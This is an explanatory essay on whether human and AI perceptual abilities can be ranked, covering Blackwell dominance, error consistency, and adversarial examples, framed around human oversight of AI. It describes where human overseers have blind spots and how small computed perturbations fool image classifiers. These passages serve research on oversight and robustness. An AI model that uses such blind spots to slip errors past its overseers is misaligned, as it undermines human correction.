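# Are human and model perceptual abilities ranked or incomparable, and what follows for overseeing AI

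## What does it mean to rank two perceivers?

Research on human and machine perception compares what people and AI models can detect in the same material, such as objects in photographs, signs of disease in scans, or mistakes in code. The public often hears the results as a single verdict, such as "human-level" or "superhuman", which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people and models can be ranked. This matters because people check the output of AI systems for errors, and they can't correct errors they don't notice.

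Poplin, Corrado and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. It could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given a random photograph of each sex, it would tell which was which 97 times in 100. Doctors had not thought that retinal photographs held this information in any form they could measure. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, gave vision-language models (which take images and text as input and answer in text) puzzles like those in children's textbooks. In one kind, the solver has to follow a line through a tangle. Adults solved every puzzle of that kind. Of six leading commercial models from 2025, three solved none.

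The person and the model have each been better at seeing in one result. Asking which is better overall is also imprecise, because "the model" refers to a retinal network in one result and a chatbot in the other.

### Dominance and incomparability

Height puts people in a total order, because for any two people, either one is taller or they tie. If one person ranks above another only when they are both taller and heavier, some pairs can't be ranked. For example, neither a tall, light person nor a short, heavy one exceeds the other on both measures. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

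The same idea applies to perceivers, meaning any person, group of people or model that takes in a stimulus and gives a judgement about it. Once the test items are sorted into kinds, *p*(A, *k*) is the share of items of kind *k* that perceiver A gets right. A's competence profile is the list of these rates for all kinds. A dominates B if *p*(A, *k*) is at least as high as *p*(B, *k*) for every kind and higher for at least one. The two are then ranked. If each does better than the other on some kind of item, they are incomparable.

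Two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested supply a small example. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Kind of puzzle | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Connect the Lines | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Logic Patterns | 67.9 | 67.9 |

On these rows the two models are incomparable. Over the whole benchmark, which has 22 kinds of puzzle, Gemini scored 49.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4, and a reader of those two numbers would have no way of guessing that GPT-5.2 led anywhere. (The middle row deserves some caution. Its percentages correspond to a set of 19 puzzles, of which GPT-5.2 solved six and Gemini two or three, and a gap of that size could be luck.)

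Adults beat both models on all 22 kinds, so people dominate within this benchmark. But dominance always depends on which skills are tested, and the benchmark's designers picked skills that young children have. If we added guessing a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and let the retinal network answer for the models, people would no longer dominate.

Incomparability also depends on how finely the list of kinds is divided. If every item counts as its own kind, two perceivers are incomparable whenever each gets something right that the other gets wrong. That would include two equally skilled radiologists, and probably the same radiologist on Monday and Tuesday. A claim of incomparability is informative only if someone already had a reason to separate the kinds, as a hospital does for types of tumour.

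### What an average adds

An average always produces a ranking. The evaluator chooses a weight for each kind of item, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplies each perceiver's success rates by those weights and adds up the results. This gives each perceiver a single score, so either one scores higher or they tie.

With equal weights on the three rows above, Gemini scores 54.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 51.7. If Connect the Lines makes up half the test and the other two kinds a quarter each, Gemini scores 44.4 and GPT-5.2 scores 46.7. The order reverses, without any change in either model, once the test contains more than about one and a half Connect the Lines puzzles for every Lines Observation puzzle.

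In any table, if A dominates B, no choice of weights can put B ahead. If the two are incomparable, either can be put ahead by placing nearly all the weight on a kind where it does better. Which of them has the higher average therefore depends partly on the perceivers and partly on whoever assembled the test.

The ranking also depends on the formula used to combine scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models in ten domains of human cognition, finds a "jagged" profile, and reduces it to a single percentage, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) computes both arithmetic and geometric means of the same domain scores. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score greatly lowers the result. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the three rows above is 42.1 for Gemini and 49.2 for GPT-5.2, which reverses their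 order under the ordinary average.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework, plots a system's profile across ten faculties against a sample of people. One of its hypothetical systems beats the human median on all ten, which comes close to dominance over a composite person who is median at everything. Few real people match that composite, and many in the sample might still beat the system at whatever they do best.

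Counting wins instead of averaging scores can produce a circular ranking once there are three candidates. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated each measure of some older language models as a voter. On an exam in formal logic, accuracy ranked GPT-4 first, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5. Speed and brevity gave different orders, and a majority of the three measures put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Searching over sets of three measures, they found circles like this in 51 of 57 exam subjects. Averaging ranks avoids the circles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two already on the list, which happened in 44 of the 57 subjects.

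Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem shows that a better voting rule won't fix this. With three or more candidates, no rule that uses only the voters' orderings can always return a consistent ranking while also respecting unanimity, comparing two candidates without regard to a third, and preventing any single voter from dictating the result. Success rates offer a way out because they give the size of a lead, such as forty points or two, as well as the order. Averaging uses that extra information, but somebody has to choose the weights.

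### Whether an overall comparison exists

Writers on the subject easily slip between three claims about people and models: that they differ, that neither dominates the other, and that no fair overall comparison of them exists. Each claim is stronger than the one before. One can dominate even when they differ, as with the adults and the chatbots on the children's puzzles. Showing that neither dominates requires evidence that people are reliably better at some things and models at others. Even then, one may plainly be the better choice for a given job.

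Philosophers of language have worked on the last step. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) ask how a person's heart health, joint health, freedom from disease and other dimensions of health combine into "healthier overall". "Better at seeing" seems to be the same type of comparative. Under one candidate rule, the Strong Pareto Rule, Suzy is at least as healthy as Bill only if she is at least as healthy in every respect. This is the same as dominance, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that it fits the way people talk, because it leaves far too many pairs unranked. A weighted sum ranks every pair, but infinitely many weightings are possible and usually nothing singles one out.

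Their own proposal is that context rules out some ways of combining the dimensions and leaves the rest admissible. "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is determinately true if it holds on every admissible combination, and neither determinately true nor determinately false if it holds on only some. This lets us rank some perceivers when neither dominates, without relying on a simple average. Suppose a job involves at least as much Lines Observation as Connect the Lines. Then every admissible weighted average of the three rows above puts Gemini ahead of GPT-5.2, so Gemini is the better choice for that job even though it does not dominate.

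Even this is difficult for some comparisons. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* highlights Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that plausible-looking rules for combining dimensions contradict one another when the dimensions use different types of scale. A test that combined success rates with an expert's ranking of picture descriptions might have this problem.

Ruth Chang discusses such cases within the theory of value in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), using the example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo is more creative. Chang holds that "better" always means better in some stated respect, and that a comparison is incomplete without one. Philosophers had explained the hard cases by ignorance (one is better, or they tie, and we cannot tell), by vagueness, or by saying that the two cannot be compared at all. Chang proposes that the two may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides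 better, worse and equal.

Suppose neither artist is more creative. If they were exactly equal, the slightest improvement in one would make him the more creative, and it seems not to, so they are not equal either. Now suppose Michelangelo gets worse in a single respect, by tiny steps, until he is a hopeless sculptor whom Mozart clearly surpasses. If one tiny step in one respect cannot destroy comparability, Mozart must have been comparable with Michelangelo all along. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this is most plausibly the old puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain seems to matter, and that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". The objection is serious, but we don't need to settle it to discuss perceivers. We need only Chang's definition of "incomparable", which is that no comparison holds at all. Two perceivers need not be incomparable in this sense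 just because neither dominates the other. They might be on a par, vaguely ranked, or firmly ranked for a given purpose.

### Which person, which model

Every success rate describes a particular perceiver working under particular conditions. The adult scores on the children's puzzles come from 16 people, all with university degrees. A majority vote among the 16 would count as a different perceiver, and would probably score higher than their average. Expert scores also vary by subject. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, includes a sample report in which microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms. The standard requires developers who report a human baseline to state how much time people had and what resources they could use, because people without time,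 tools or a reason to try will score low and make the model look stronger than it is. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* argues that claims of "super-human" performance often rest on baselines that are not rigorous enough to support them.

A model's performance also varies with its settings. The largest Qwen3-VL model solved 22.2% of the children's puzzles in the version that reasons at length before answering, and 19.5% in the version that does not. A model that can crop and enlarge an image is a different perceiver from the same model without those tools, much as a person with a magnifying glass and an hour to look differs from one who gets a glance.

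These details rest on a distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does in a test. Noam Chomsky introduced it in linguistics. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake, for example, still knows the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people and machines have neglected the distinction, and takes examples from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they may drop toys only because of poor motor control. Sometimes a difference remains even when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned words and short phrases but never the grammar.

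A competence profile, despite its name, records performance. If a model fails at tracing lines, it may be unable to follow a line, or it may follow the line but get the answer wrong when putting it into words. The effect of a better tool or a different answer format would depend on which explanation is right. But for someone who relies on a perceiver to catch errors today, performance under working conditions is what matters, because a reviewer who needs an hour to find a flaw will miss it in thirty seconds.

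### Scalable oversight

Such a reviewer is an overseer, meaning the person, model or team that judges a model's outputs for training, evaluation or monitoring. Scalable oversight tries to keep that judgement reliable as models surpass the people who make it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as using a limited amount of human oversight well, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Under both definitions, oversight depends on detecting errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's capability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. *AI Agents Push Humans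 Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that AI systems make errors in patterns that a review of their outputs does not detect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes overseers as "weaker but trustworthy" systems, whether people, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators. "Weaker" suggests a ranking, while Bowman's "most skills" leaves room for some on which people stay ahead. If overseer and model are incomparable, the overseer will catch some flaws that the model would miss in its own work, but will also have blind spots, which are kinds of flaw that it fails to detect however often they occur.

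## When is one detector better than another for every purpose?

An overseer checking a model's work can mistakenly pass a flawed item or reject a sound one. Accuracy counts both mistakes together, so researchers who study detection report two rates instead. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags.

Suppose detector A has 90% hits and 30% false alarms, while detector B has 60% hits and 5% false alarms. A misses fewer flaws, and B wastes less of everyone's time. If half of all items are flawed, the expected loss per item is

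0.5 × (1 − hit rate) × cost of a miss + 0.5 × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The table gives the result for two pairs of costs. Its last column shows the smallest possible loss from treating every item the same way, without consulting either detector.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
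| 1 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A is the better choice in the first row and B in the second. In the second row, acting on A's flags is worse than passing everything unread, so a sensible owner of A would ignore it and lose 0.50, which is still more than B's 0.30.

Which detector is better depends as much on how common flaws are as on how much harm each kind of error does. When half the items are flawed, A is better than B if a miss does more than five-sixths as much harm as a false alarm. When one item in ten is flawed, A is better only if a miss does more than 7.5 times as much harm.

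### ROC curves

Most detectors can be more or less strict. A reviewer can flag everything that looks odd or only what is plainly wrong, and if a model outputs a score, its user can set the cut-off anywhere. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these choices. *Statistical Inference of Optimal Allocations I* (2024) defines it as the highest hit rate any decision rule can reach under each limit on false alarms. The AUC of 0.97 in the retinal study is the area under such a curve.

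Even a detector that only answers yes or no has a curve, because its user can act on only some of its flags or flag extra items at random. Acting on a random two-thirds of A's flags gives 60% hits and 20% false alarms. Acting on all of them and flagging some of the remaining items at random gives more hits and more false alarms than A alone. A's curve therefore consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 0) to A's own point and one from there to (1, 1), and B's curve has the same form.

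The two curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 22%. Someone who can tolerate only 5% false alarms gets 60% hits from B and 15% from A. Someone who can tolerate 30% gets 90% from A and at most 71% from B. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.80 for A and 0.775 for B, so a ranking by AUC would put A first without showing that the curves cross.

The perceivers behind A and B may still see equally well, and differ in performance but not competence. One person rating each item's suspiciousness on a scale could produce both pairs of rates by using a lenient cut-off for A's and a strict one for B's. If two perceivers differ only in caution, telling the more lenient one to be stricter removes the difference. To show that they have different evidence, a tester has to collect graded ratings from both and compare the full curves.

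### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every purpose exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. This means that someone who saw only the first source's output could reproduce the second's by adding noise that does not depend on the truth. For example, a detector C with 60% hits and 20% false alarms is a garbling of A, because anyone who has A can build C by discarding a third of A's flags at random.

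*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three conditions that always hold or fail together:

- The worse source is a garbling of the better one.
- Every decision strategy that the worse source makes possible is also possible with the better one.
- Everyone does at least as well with the better source, whatever they believe beforehand about the frequency of flaws and whatever their mistakes cost.

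When the conditions hold, the better source "Blackwell-dominates" the other.

One part of the proof is easy, because anyone with the better source can add the noise themselves and so do whatever the owner of the garbled source can do. The harder part is to show that if B is not a garbling of A, then B is strictly better for somebody. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) does this with a separating hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a line drawn between a point and a region. When the only possibilities are flawed and sound, the argument can be drawn on the ROC plot. B's point lies above A's curve, so a straight line can pass between them, and its slope corresponds to how bad false alarms are relative to misses for someone who is better off with B. A line with slope 4 works here, which at even odds means that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, as in the second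 row of the table.

Blackwell's theorem ranks some pairs of detectors that competence profiles leave unranked. Suppose we treat flawed and sound items as two kinds, and A gets 90% and 70% of them right, while C gets 60% and 80%. Each detector does better on one kind, so neither dominates in the sense defined earlier. But C does better on sound items only because it flags less. A's user could match C by flagging less too, so A is at least as good for every purpose.

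B's lead over A on sound items is more substantial. An imitation of B built from A's output could reach only 15% hits at B's 5% false-alarm rate, and an imitation of A built from B's output could reach only 71% hits at A's false-alarm rate. Neither detector is a garbling of the other, so they are incomparable in Blackwell's sense as well.

When there are only two states of the world, one source dominates another exactly when the region of hit and false-alarm rates it makes available contains the other's (Goela and Raginsky, 2018, *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*). Equivalently, its ROC curve lies nowhere below the other's.

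With three or more states, a single ROC curve is not enough to compare detectors. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, gives a three-state example in which one source reveals only whether the state is the first and another reveals only whether it is the third. Suppose code may be insecure, sound or slow. A person who spots every security hole and a model that spots every slow loop would be incomparable in this way, although each has a perfect ROC curve for its own kind of flaw.

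A detector can provide more information than another and still be the worse choice for some purposes. When half the items are flawed, A's verdicts carry 0.296 bits of information about whether an item is flawed and B's carry 0.281, but B is the better choice if false alarms are especially harmful. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that a source's value also depends on how much of its information is relevant to the decision.

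The theorem assumes that people make the best possible use of the information they receive. An overseer who doesn't know a detector's hit and false-alarm rates can't tell when to ignore it, and so may do worse with a dominant detector than with an inferior one. A perceiver may also misuse its own evidence. A sharp photograph Blackwell-dominates a shrunken copy, since software can always shrink the sharp one, but a network misled by fine detail might still do better with the copy.

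### How far one source falls short

Blackwell's order tells us that neither A nor B dominates, but not how much anyone would lose by having the wrong one. Lucien Le Cam supplied a measure of this in the 1960s, called deficiency. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, defines the deficiency of A with respect to B as

δ(A, B) = inf over *T* of sup over θ of ‖*T*P(A, θ) − P(B, θ)‖

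Here θ is the state of the world, P(A, θ) is the distribution of A's outputs in that state, and *T* is a garbling. The bars stand for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The deficiency is the largest mismatch between the garbled A and B in any state, using the garbling that makes this largest mismatch as small as possible.

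The best imitation of B from A's output follows 54% of A's flags. Its hit rate is about 49% and its false-alarm rate about 16%, each 0.1125 away from B's. The best imitation of A from B's output is 0.137 away from A. Both distances are above zero, so the detectors are incomparable. If either were zero, the detectors would be ranked or equivalent.

Le Cam proved that deficiency also limits the extra loss from making decisions with A instead of B. If the loss from a mistake is at most 1, a user of A who chooses well loses at most 0.1125 more per item than a user of B. The difference reaches 0.1125 when one item in four is flawed and both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1. The user of B then loses 0.1375 per item, while the user of A loses 0.25, the same as someone who passes every item.

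Deficiency is useful when neither source dominates, because a small value means the choice hardly matters. It can also be too pessimistic, since it covers every decision problem, including ones no overseer will face. As Mariucci notes, exact calculations are rare for anything more complicated than an example like this.

An organisation may also have access to both detectors and choose one after it learns the task. Wang shows that such a set of sources is at least as good as a single alternative source for every purpose exactly when some lottery over the set Blackwell-dominates the alternative. The lottery draws one source at random, independently of the truth, and reveals both which source it drew and that source's signal.

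A detector D might have a 70% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate. At that false-alarm rate, A can reach 60% hits and B can reach 66%, so neither dominates D. Choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss reaches 76% hits at the same overall false-alarm rate, provided the user knows which detector was picked and acts accordingly. The coin toss therefore dominates D, and choosing the right detector for each job does at least as well as the coin toss. Two incomparable detectors can thus make a third redundant, even if nobody pools their judgements on the same item.

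### Whether two perceivers fail on the same items

Blackwell's test compares detectors by how each performs alone. Two reviewers with the same hit and false-alarm rates therefore tie for every purpose, even if they miss different flaws. How much their misses overlap doesn't matter to someone who can employ only one of them, but it determines whether the other is worth having as a second opinion.

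Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two perceivers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are their accuracies. Cohen's kappa is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds expected agreement, divided by the largest possible excess. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items, 0 if their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less.

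Suppose two perceivers each get 90% of 1,000 images right, and 60 of their errors fall on the same images. Each makes another 40 errors that the other does not, which leaves 860 images that both get right. They agree on 920 images, or 92%. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency as the share of results that one perceiver copies from another. This holds if the perceiver copies the other's result, right or wrong, on that share of the items and otherwise gets items right at random at the same accuracy. The two perceivers above behave as if one copied 56% of the other's results.

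This reading depends on equal accuracies. If one perceiver is 90% accurate and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 70% of items, and error consistency cannot exceed 0.29 even if the less accurate one makes every error the other makes. If one of them is perfect, error consistency is always 0. A model that becomes much more accurate than people will therefore tend to score as less like them, because it has stopped making some of their mistakes. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items with about 75% accuracy and using at least 1,000 trials. At 400 trials, the margin of uncertainty can still span 0.2.

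Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to data from ten people and to convolutional networks, which analyse an image through layers of small local filters. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Error consistency on these pictures averaged 0.331 between people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, so that design had hardly changed which pictures the network got wrong.

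Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a perceiver gives. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, point out that one system may mistake bears for cats while another mistakes them for books. Their own measure, misclassification agreement, takes only the items that both perceivers get wrong and asks how often they choose the same wrong label, again beyond chance. (CAPA, a similarity measure for language models, also takes the answers themselves into account.)

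### Noise and the human-human ceiling

A low error consistency does not prove that two perceivers differ. Suppose a perceiver always gets 800 of 1,000 images right and effectively tosses a coin on the other 200, for an accuracy of 90%. If it goes through the images twice, we can expect both attempts to be wrong on 50 of the hard images, and each to be wrong alone on another 50. The two attempts then agree on 90% of all images, which gives an error consistency of 0.44. The perceiver has the same abilities both times, yet its two runs overlap less than those of the two perceivers in the earlier example.

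If a perceiver's errors came from lapses of attention that were equally likely on any image, error consistency between its runs would be about 0. Low error consistency therefore does not by itself show that two perceivers use different strategies. Errors unique to one perceiver are also weak evidence of different blind spots, since each run in this example had 50 such errors.

One remedy is to show the same items to the same perceiver more than once. Getting an item wrong every time suggests a blind spot, while sometimes getting it right suggests noise. Repeating items is easy with a model, but people may remember the pictures, so researchers usually compare people with one another instead and use their agreement as a ceiling on what to expect from a model.

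*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) shows how to bound such a ceiling. Each model gave the same ranking of face pairs for everyone who saw the same pictures, but people's rankings varied, so even an ideal model could not have matched everyone. For the upper bound, the researchers averaged all participants' rankings and measured how well the average predicted each person's ranking. This slightly overstates how well the average predicts, because it includes the ranking being predicted. For the lower bound, they left each person's ranking out of the average used to predict it.

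Another approach corrects for unreliability on both sides. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) gives a formula from Rajalingham and colleagues:

corrected agreement = ρ(m, h) / √(ρ(m, m) × ρ(h, h))

Here ρ(m, h) is the correlation between the model's responses and people's. The other two terms measure how well one random half of the model's responses predicts the other half, and the same for people's responses. If model and people correlate at 0.48, the people's halves correlate at 0.64 and the model is perfectly repeatable, the corrected correlation is 0.48 / √(1 × 0.64), or 0.60. The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. *Pixels over Symbols* reports the uncorrected correlation and gives the people's reliability as the ceiling.

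Average agreement between pairs of people is a reference point, not a strict maximum, because a model that gives the majority answer on every image can agree with individuals more than they agree with one another. The average also reflects both each person's inconsistency from one showing to the next and lasting differences between people, and only repeated showings can separate the two.

### People and models on distorted images

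*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy and errors of people and 31 models. It used existing data in which both sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures came in 65 distorted conditions, including several strengths of blur, noise and reduced contrast, with four people in each condition. Most of the models were from before 2022.

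Blur and noise settings have no natural common scale, so the researchers graded each condition by how much it reduced people's accuracy. They first transformed the accuracy scores to stretch out differences near 100%. Then they subtracted people's average score on clean pictures from their average on distorted ones and divided by the spread of the clean scores. The conditions fell into four groups: close to normal, moderately hard, very hard, and so extreme that people were guessing. They left the extreme group out of the comparison with models because agreement means little when people are guessing.

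Models were usually more accurate than people on clean or barely distorted pictures, but people were often more accurate under strong blur. The errors followed a more consistent pattern, and for almost all models, people's errors were closer to other people's than to the model's. The size of this gap varied with the distortion. On moderately hard pictures, several models agreed with people on which wrong label to choose almost as much as people agreed with each other.

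The models' ranking also changed. The comparison included convolutional networks, vision transformers (which relate patches across an image to one another) and vision-language models. Xu and colleagues scored each model by dividing its agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, averaging two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement.

| Distortion | More human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
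|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Strong | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its results section agrees with its abstract and the table. So the order of models from more to less "human-like" can also reverse with the choice of test items. Architecture may not be the cause, since the vision-language models were trained on different data from most of the others, and Xu and colleagues leave open how much training contributed.

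People are no longer more accurate than the best newer models on distorted images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that models were unlikely to have met in training, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They collected 11,400 trials from 19 people, with bonuses for good performance, tested 58 vision models, and found that the best models matched or beat the best people.

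Most models that are more accurate than people still make different errors from people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on black silhouettes of objects and compared them with ten people from an earlier experiment. In Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 analysis of silhouettes, people had averaged 75% and convolutional networks 54%. In the 2026 test, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34 reached the human-human ceiling for error consistency, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest, and the median of the other 30 was 78% of the ceiling. The exact number of models at the ceiling is uncertain because the test had only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. The general difference between people and machines is more certain, because it remained when Klein and colleagues added margins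 of uncertainty to an earlier comparison of 52 models on distorted pictures.

Some of that difference comes from fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred pictures before giving them to a model trained to match images with captions. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The previous best model had scored 0.31, and the new score halved the gap between that model and the level of agreement among people. Shrinking each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it again gave 0.35. The people had seen each picture, unblurred, for a fifth of a second, and when viewing is that brief, the eye and the early stages of visual processing also filter out fine detail. Shrinking a picture is a garbling in Blackwell's sense, so the model's errors became more like people's when it had less information.

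## What do adversarial examples show about how people and models see?

If blurring a picture makes a model's errors more like people's, fine detail probably affects the model's answers more than theirs. The extreme case is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered by a small, computed change so that a model misjudges it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one, a photograph of a panda altered so slightly that people could not see the difference. An image-recognition network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

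Whether adversarial examples show that people see better than models depends on why small changes to an image fool models, and on whether anyone has searched as hard for changes that fool people.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the flip with arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds the results to get a score, say positive for "gibbon" and negative for "panda". A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and someone may change each number by 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

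If every change pushes the score the same way, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6.02

If each change goes up or down at random, most of them cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a score of −3 gives "panda" a probability of 95%, and a score of +3 gives "gibbon" a probability of 95%. The aligned change is enough to move the score from −3 to +3. The random change alters every number in the picture by as much as the aligned change does, but it shifts the probabilities by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

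A network can therefore cope with ordinary noise and still be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, changing pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which people can still read easily. A standard network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Two networks trained on digits with random noise misread 86.2% and 90.4%, while one trained on adversarial examples misread 17.9%.

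Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because the networks behave almost linearly near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing a network's response along the line from a picture to its adversarial version. The response was made up of many linear pieces, significantly more than along a line in a random direction. The networks are thus unusually nonlinear in the directions that fool them, which counts against near-linearity as the cause. Adding up tiny changes across a great many inputs still explains how an invisible change can affect the output, but not what the network learned in training that made those particular directions matter.

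### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

One answer is that the network learned something true. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

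E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an adversary has made the most damaging allowed change δ to each picture:

E[inf over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

An invented example shows how one feature can be excellent evidence and also fragile. Suppose cat photographs contain a faint pattern that shifts each of the 150,528 numbers by 0.001, and dog photographs contain the same pattern in reverse. Every number also varies independently for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1. No single pixel tells you anything worth knowing. But a network that adds up all the numbers, with the signs that match the pattern, gets a total of about +151 for a typical cat and −151 for a typical dog, with a standard deviation of only 39. It will be right more than 9,999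 times in 10,000. If an adversary now changes each number by 0.004 against the pattern, the typical cat's total falls to about −452. (Real photographs are less tidy, since neighbouring pixels vary together.)

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image collections contain such features by building a training set whose labels looked wrong. For each training picture, they chose a new class and added a small change that made a standard network assign that class. They then relabelled the picture to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

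One version used new classes chosen at random, and the other used a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, became "cats". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary pictures from two collections. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
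| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results in the last row are the hardest to explain away. Every visible dog in that training set had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would have called ordinary dogs "cats" and scored close to zero. With random labels, the added change could have leaked a little visible information about the new class, and Gabriel Goh, who replied to the paper, found a small leak of this kind. Under the fixed rule, a leak would have had to outweigh everything else visible in the picture, which pointed to the wrong class, to produce these results.

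The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule set. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set, as one would expect if those designs pick up the same fragile features as the original. The researchers also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to fool, so the weakness comes partly from the data.

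On this account, the network is working as trained when its answer flips. Its training rewarded it for using any feature that predicts the label, without favoring ears and tails. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon", since people chose the standard by which the two panda images count as the same.

### Real features or artefacts

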